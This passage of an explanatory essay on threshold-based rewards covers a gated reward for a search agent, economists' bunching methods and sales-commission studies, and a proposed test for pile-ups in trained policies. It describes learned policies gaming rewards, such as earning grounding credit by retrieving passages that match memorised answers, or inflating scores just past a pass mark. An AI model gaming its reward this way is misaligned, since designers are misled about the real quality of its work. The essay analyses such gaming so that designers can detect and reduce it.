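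By step 1,000, the training score was about 0.50 and about 88% of answers were grounded. But the share of test answers that exactly matched the reference had fallen from about 27% to 20%. Around step 1,300, training collapsed as the outputs became extremely long. Verma doubled the length limit, and training collapsed again. Many of the project's early tests had only about 36 questions per dataset, so the exact size of the fall in accuracy is uncertain.

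For example, suppose a reward has two terms, 1 for a right answer and $w$ for a grounded one. Policy A gets 30% of questions right and grounds 30% of its answers, while policy B gets 20% right and grounds 90%. A gate gives the $w$ only when the answer is also right. For simplicity, assume that grounding and correctness are independent.

| Reward | Careful policy | Showy policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, $w = 0.5$ | 0.45 | 0.65 |
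| Gated, $w = 0.5$ | 0.345 | 0.29 |
| Gated, $w = 1.5$ | 0.435 | 0.47 |

With the summed reward, the showy policy earns more whenever $w$ is above about 0.17. The gate raises that limit to about 1.1, which makes the reward much harder to game, but a designer can still undo this by giving the extra terms too much weight.

Verma used a smooth gate rather than a step:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\times(\text{grounding} - \text{penalties})$$

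Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0.5 to 0.73 as F1 goes from 0 to 1. The factor in front of the bracket is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a perfect match, so partly right answers still get some credit for good habits. This is more useful than the benefit Verma claims for a smooth gate, which is that it keeps the reward differentiable, because GRPO doesn't need a differentiable reward.

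The gated agent did better than an ungated one in a later comparison, but neither collapsed, so summing the reward terms can't fully explain the earlier collapse. Dropping the extra terms wasn't a good alternative, because a run rewarded on F1 alone made many needless searches and then collapsed.

The gate removes any reward for good habits in completely wrong answers, but it leaves several problems:

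- A wrong answer earns 0 whether the agent ran one search or twenty, so the penalties no longer discourage waste on questions that the agent gets wrong.
- If the penalties exceed the grounding reward by more than about 1.37, a perfect answer earns less than a completely wrong one.
- An agent that answers from memory can still earn the grounding reward by retrieving a passage that contains the same words.
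- If nearly every answer is wrong, the gate stays closed and the agent learns nothing about good habits. Verma recommends training on examples first in that case.

### What the flat regions erased

In all these studies, the differences that the flat region erased were mostly noise or mattered little to the true objective. This explanation fits the hedging experiment most clearly, because the researchers planted the irrelevant preference themselves. It fits the experiments with real reward models only approximately. Grouping GRM's scores also erased some real differences in quality, yet accuracy on MATH rose from 39.5% to 45.9% under the weak KL penalty. A step can therefore help even when it discards useful information, if it also discards enough noise. *Echo-N1* fits the same explanation, but its comparison doesn't show how much of the erased difference was noise.

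The proof for tiered rewards assumes that all the states in a tier are equally good, as the designer declares. Differences between states in the same tier still mattered for learning, since adding tiers usually made agents learn faster.

The drone example meets the condition if command changes below 0.12 are harmless in flight. Lower thresholds gave smoother commands with little effect on the task reward, so a designer who wanted the smoothest flight could have set the threshold lower. Truncation in DLER is similar because length doesn't affect the reward for answers within the limit, and a difference of a few hundred tokens there hardly matters to most users.

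Verma's gate meets the condition only if the designer cares only about right answers. If each search costs money, a wrong answer after twenty searches is worse than a wrong answer after one, but the gate gives both the same reward. A penalty for each search, applied outside the gate, would restore the difference. The penalty would have to be small, or the agent could earn more reward by giving up on hard questions without searching.

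## Field evidence from people paid by threshold

Most of the evidence so far comes from a handful of training runs. Economists have far more data on people, because tax codes, pensions and pay plans contain many notches and kinks, and official records can cover every firm in a country. They have also developed statistical methods for testing whether a threshold changed people's behaviour. Researchers seldom apply these methods to learned policies, though most of the methods would need little adapting.

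### How economists measure bunching

A pile-up of outcomes on the rewarded side of a threshold is hard to interpret without knowing how many would have been there anyway. Alosa (2025) describes the standard method for estimating this in *Bunching Techniques to Identify Threshold Effects*. Economists sort outcomes into narrow ranges, count the outcomes in each, and fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the ranges near the threshold. The curve estimates how many outcomes the omitted ranges would have held without the threshold.

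For example, suppose a tax applies to all of a firm's revenue once that revenue passes a limit, which makes the limit a notch:

| Revenue | Actual firms | Firms expected from the curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the limit | 160 | 100 | +60 |
| Just above the limit | 60 | 95 | −35 |
| The next range up | 65 | 90 | −25 |

The 60 extra firms below the limit should have come from above it, so the economist extends the omitted range upwards until the number of firms missing above the limit is also 60. Dividing 60 by the expected 100 gives an excess of 0.6.

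Several things can bias this estimate. People like round numbers, so incomes pile up at 10,000 with or without a tax threshold there. Another rule may start at the same point. Some people can't adjust their income or don't know about the threshold, which makes the pile-up smaller than the incentive would suggest. A large notch may also drive some firms out of business, so that more firms are missing above the threshold than have appeared below it. Finally, the curve estimates a distribution that nobody observed. Where possible, economists replace it with real data, such as data on the same population before the rule began or on a similar group that the rule doesn't cover.

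Alosa describes a study by Harju, Matikka and Rauhanen that shows a pile-up can mislead. In Finland, firms with revenue below €8,500 didn't have to file value-added tax. Until 2004, crossing that threshold created a tax notch. A relief scheme then turned it into a kink, but firms above the threshold still had to do the paperwork, which became simpler in 2010. By comparing the three periods, the researchers found that firms stayed below €8,500 mainly to avoid the paperwork, which they treated as a cost of about €1,300. Leaving out that cost made firms seem far more responsive to tax, with an elasticity of 0.55 instead of 0.016. A designer who finds a pile-up in an agent's results has the same problem, because several reward terms may change at the same point.

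People sometimes respond more strongly to a threshold itself than to the money attached to it. Alosa also describes a study by Seibold of 644 points at which German pension benefits change abruptly. Workers' responses to the official retirement ages were on average seven times as large as their responses to purely financial incentives.

### Discounts for closing a deal in the right quarter

*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) studied salespeople at a large business-software company. Their commission rate rose with their sales in the quarter. *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2013), a blog post on the research, describes a typical schedule that starts at 2% for sales of $100,000 and reaches 8% at $1 million and 25% at $8 million.

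Each new rate probably applied only to sales above its threshold, which would make every threshold a kink. If it applied to all of the quarter's sales, every threshold would be a notch. Larkin calls the scheme "accelerating". *Kinks as Goals* (Kuhn and Yu, 2021) defines an accelerator as a threshold where the slope of pay rises but its level doesn't, and it lists Larkin's study among those of accelerating schemes.

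Even without a notch, rising commission rates give a salesperson a reason to close deals in the same quarter. Suppose the rate is 5% on the first $500,000 of a quarter's sales and 8% on the rest. Two $500,000 deals earn the salesperson $50,000 if they close in different quarters and $65,000 if they close in the same one. If the second customer will sign early only for a 10% discount, the salesperson still earns $61,000. The company loses $50,000 of revenue and pays $11,000 more in commission.

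The salespeople behaved much as this arithmetic suggests. According to the blog post, 75% of sales took place on the last day of the quarter and 5% on the first. Those figures alone don't show that commissions were responsible. *The Cost of Comp Plans* (Kwak, 2014), a commentary by a former software executive, drew a reply from a reader with 25 years in the industry, who blamed managers chasing quarterly results. The reader added that salespeople usually needed permission for discounts above 30%, the average in Larkin's data.

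Larkin's main comparison is more convincing because it uses differences between deals. The data covered nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years. As Kwak explains, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned on each deal if it had closed one quarter earlier or later, then estimated how much larger the discount was when a deal closed in the quarter that paid the salesperson most. This gain depends on the salesperson's other sales, so it can differ between salespeople who face the same end-of-quarter pressure from managers. Larkin also checked whether the result came from the company charging different customers different prices, and found that it didn't.

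The lower prices cost the company 6% to 8% of its revenue, which the blog post says is about as much as it paid in commissions. This figure covers only the discounts, not the net effect of the pay plan. Kwak points out that the plan may also have made people work harder, and Larkin's comparison doesn't include a period with a flat commission rate.

### Two firms that changed their pay plans

*A Structural Model of Sales-Force Compensation Dynamics* (Misra and Nair, 2009) observed such a change among 87 salespeople at an American contact-lens manufacturer, studied over three years. *Homogenous Contracts for Heterogeneous Agents* (Daljord, Misra and Nair, 2015) describes the original plan. Each salesperson received a salary, plus commission on sales between a quarterly quota and a ceiling. The sales count restarted every quarter, and the firm could change the quota based on past performance.

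Pay was therefore flat below the quota and above the ceiling. In Rigoglioso (2011), an article from Stanford's business school, Nair explains that salespeople who had no chance of reaching the quota had a reason to save their effort for the next quarter. Those who had reached it could gain by postponing further sales. A good quarter might also bring a higher quota.

The firm could count visits to doctors but couldn't see how hard salespeople tried during those visits, so the researchers inferred effort from the pattern of sales. Prices were stable, salespeople didn't set them, and demand was hardly seasonal. So if someone regularly sold less when far below the quota than when close to it, the likely reason was a change in effort.

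The researchers used these patterns to estimate each person's productivity, dislike of effort and dislike of risk. They then calculated how the same people would behave under other pay plans. This structural model resembles the calculations in the second section, except that the agents' preferences are estimated from data. Using the model, the researchers predicted that removing the quotas would raise profit.

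The firm introduced a plan without quotas at the start of 2009. Revenue rose by 9%, or about $0.98 million a month. The salespeople's behaviour also changed as the model had predicted, which makes the result stronger evidence than a rise in sales alone. But everyone moved to the new plan, so there was no comparison group. The recession at the time probably held sales down, in which case the true gain was larger, but other changes at the firm could have pushed sales up. Removing the quotas also removed the fear that good sales would raise the next quota, so the 9% isn't the effect of removing the threshold alone. Nair warns that other firms may get different results.

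Kishore, Rao and colleagues (2013) studied a drug company in an emerging market that switched from a notch to a kink. The company had paid a lump sum when a territory reached its quarterly quota. At the researchers' urging, it began paying commission on all sales above a lower quota, set so that a team that just reached the old quota would earn the same as before. Across 458 territories, sales productivity rose by about 24%, with the largest gains among the weakest performers. Salespeople also did less to move sales between periods. This, too, was a before-and-after comparison, and the drug market had been growing at double-digit rates, so the estimate depends on how well the analysis allowed for that growth.

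Salespeople neglected unpaid tasks more under the new commission plan than under the old lump-sum plan, and the difference was greatest once they had met the quota. The lump-sum plan paid nothing for sales beyond the quota, so salespeople who had met it could do other work without losing income, whereas every hour of other work under the commission plan meant losing some commission. A flat region in a reward can therefore protect goals that the reward leaves out, if the agent has another reason to pursue them.

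### Thresholds that work as goals

In their own study, Kuhn and Yu found a response that pay alone doesn't explain. They examined 103 shops run by a Chinese menswear company in 2016. Each shop had a team of two to seven people, who all earned commission on the team's monthly sales. The monthly target was the shop's sales in the same month of the previous year. If the team reached it, each member received a lump sum of about $19, or 3.5% of average monthly pay, and the commission rate on further sales rose to 1.5 times the basic rate. The rate rose again to 1.8 times the basic rate at 130% of the target and to twice the basic rate at 160%, but neither of these increases came with a lump sum.

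The lump sum is a notch, so sales should pile up at the target. The two higher thresholds are kinks, where the pay schedule gets steeper, and the standard theory predicts a gap in sales around each one. Suppose a worker earns 1 per unit sold up to 100 units and 1.5 per unit after that, and selling $x$ units takes effort worth $x^2/(2n)$, where $n$ is the worker's ability. A worker with $n = 80$ does equally well by selling 80 or 120 units, for a net gain of 40. Stopping at 100 gives only 37.5. Less able workers sell fewer than 80 and more able ones sell more than 120, so nobody ends up in between.

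Kuhn and Yu tested this with daily sales. A threshold matters most on the last day of the month, and only if the team can still reach it, so they looked at last days when the team was less than three average days' sales from a threshold. They compared these with the same shop's other days, adjusting for day of the week and holidays. The table shows how often a day's sales fell in the $100 range containing the threshold.

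| Threshold | Usual chance | Extra chance when the threshold was in reach |
|---|---|---|
| Target, with lump sum | 10.3% | +9.2 points |
| 130% of target | 7.7% | +11.4 points |
| 160% of target | 5.9% | +14.9 points |

Sales piled up at all three thresholds, including the two where the theory predicts a gap. They did not pile up significantly at any of twelve false thresholds. The evidence is weakest for the highest threshold, where the margin of error runs from about 2 to 28 points and the monthly totals show no excess.

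The researchers argue that the teams used the thresholds as shared goals. Pay slips labelled the ranges above the three thresholds "Good", "Excellent" and "Superb", and some team leaders promoted the thresholds to their staff. The pile-ups were larger in bigger teams and absent in teams of two, which fits the idea that larger groups need a goal to coordinate around. They were also larger in experienced teams. If workers had mistaken the kinks for lump sums, the pile-ups should have shrunk with experience. The study can't separate the effect of the kinks from that of the labels.

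Having the target within reach raised sales on the last day by about $240, when average daily sales were $582. Sales early in the next month didn't fall, so the teams seem to have made extra sales rather than taken them from the next month. Unlike the software salespeople, they couldn't change prices, and their customers rarely wanted to wait.

Kuhn and Yu's result doesn't contradict the gain from removing quotas at the contact-lens firm, because they measured what happened when a threshold was close and didn't compare the whole plan with a constant commission rate. Half of all monthly results fell short of the target, and teams with no hope of reaching it may have slackened. Nearer thresholds may help with that problem. *Do Bonuses Enhance Sales Productivity?*, another study of sales pay, finds that quarterly bonuses help weak performers keep pace with their annual quotas, much as the milestones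 in the third section are meant to guide a learner towards a distant goal.

### Which findings apply to learned policies

Only the incentive carries over from salespeople to learned policies. An agent that maximises its reward has the same reason as a salesperson to give up something that barely affects its reward in order to cross a threshold. Whether it does so depends on the actions available to it. The software salespeople and the shop teams both had rising commission rates, but only the software salespeople could offer discounts.

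Timing games carry over from people to learned policies only in some tasks. An agent can't save work for the next training episode if each episode starts afresh. But a heating controller with a monthly energy bonus could postpone heavy use until the first of the next month.

People's responses also depend on things that a learned policy may lack. A salesperson can get tired, but a policy avoids effort only if the reward or the training method penalizes effort. Loss aversion, which means minding a loss more than an equal gain, can make people work hard to avoid falling short of a target. A standard reinforcement learner lacks this tendency unless its designer builds it in. It also takes no pride in being "Superb", so a gap is the better prediction for it at a kink where the slope rises. A language model trained on human writing might be an exception, but none of these studies tests that.

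Employees can also read a new pay plan and respond to it on the first day, whereas most learned policies can adapt to a threshold only after crossing it during training.

### A bunching test for a trained policy

A designer can run a better version of the economists' test by training the same model again with the threshold removed or moved, rather than guessing what would have happened without it.

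Suppose a reasoning model's reward drops to zero when an answer exceeds 4,000 tokens. The designer trains five copies with that limit and five with a limit of 5,000, then has all ten answer the same problems. The designer must switch off the limit during this test, because cutting answers off at 4,000 tokens would itself make answer lengths pile up there. If the limit used in training caused the pile-up, the pile-up should move with it.

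Kuhn and Yu looked only at days when a threshold was within reach. The designer could similarly use problems on which the original model wrote slightly more than 4,000 tokens, since easy problems that need 500 tokens would only dilute the result. The designer should also check false thresholds, such as 3,000 and 3,500 tokens. Kuhn and Yu allowed for similarities between days in the same shop, and the designer should likewise treat each training run as one unit, because even ten thousand answers from one run can't show whether another run would behave the same way.

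The shape of the distribution of outcomes helps to identify the incentive. A pile-up with a gap beside it suggests a notch, a pile-up alone suggests a kink where the slope falls, and a gap alone suggests a kink where the slope rises. A policy with imprecise control may keep a safety margin, so the test should cover a wide range of outcomes, not only those next to the threshold. Round numbers can also mislead, because a language model that states its confidence may favour 80% or 90% whatever the reward is.

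A threshold can do harm without causing a pile-up, since the policy may have given up far below it or never learned to reach it. A pile-up doesn't prove harm either, because with a pass mark of 0.8, a cluster of scores at 0.81 could come from work that is just good enough or from inflated scores. An independent measure of quality, like the one described in the first section, can distinguish the two. If work scored at 0.81 is no better on that measure than work scored at 0.78, the policy has probably learned to raise the score without improving the work.
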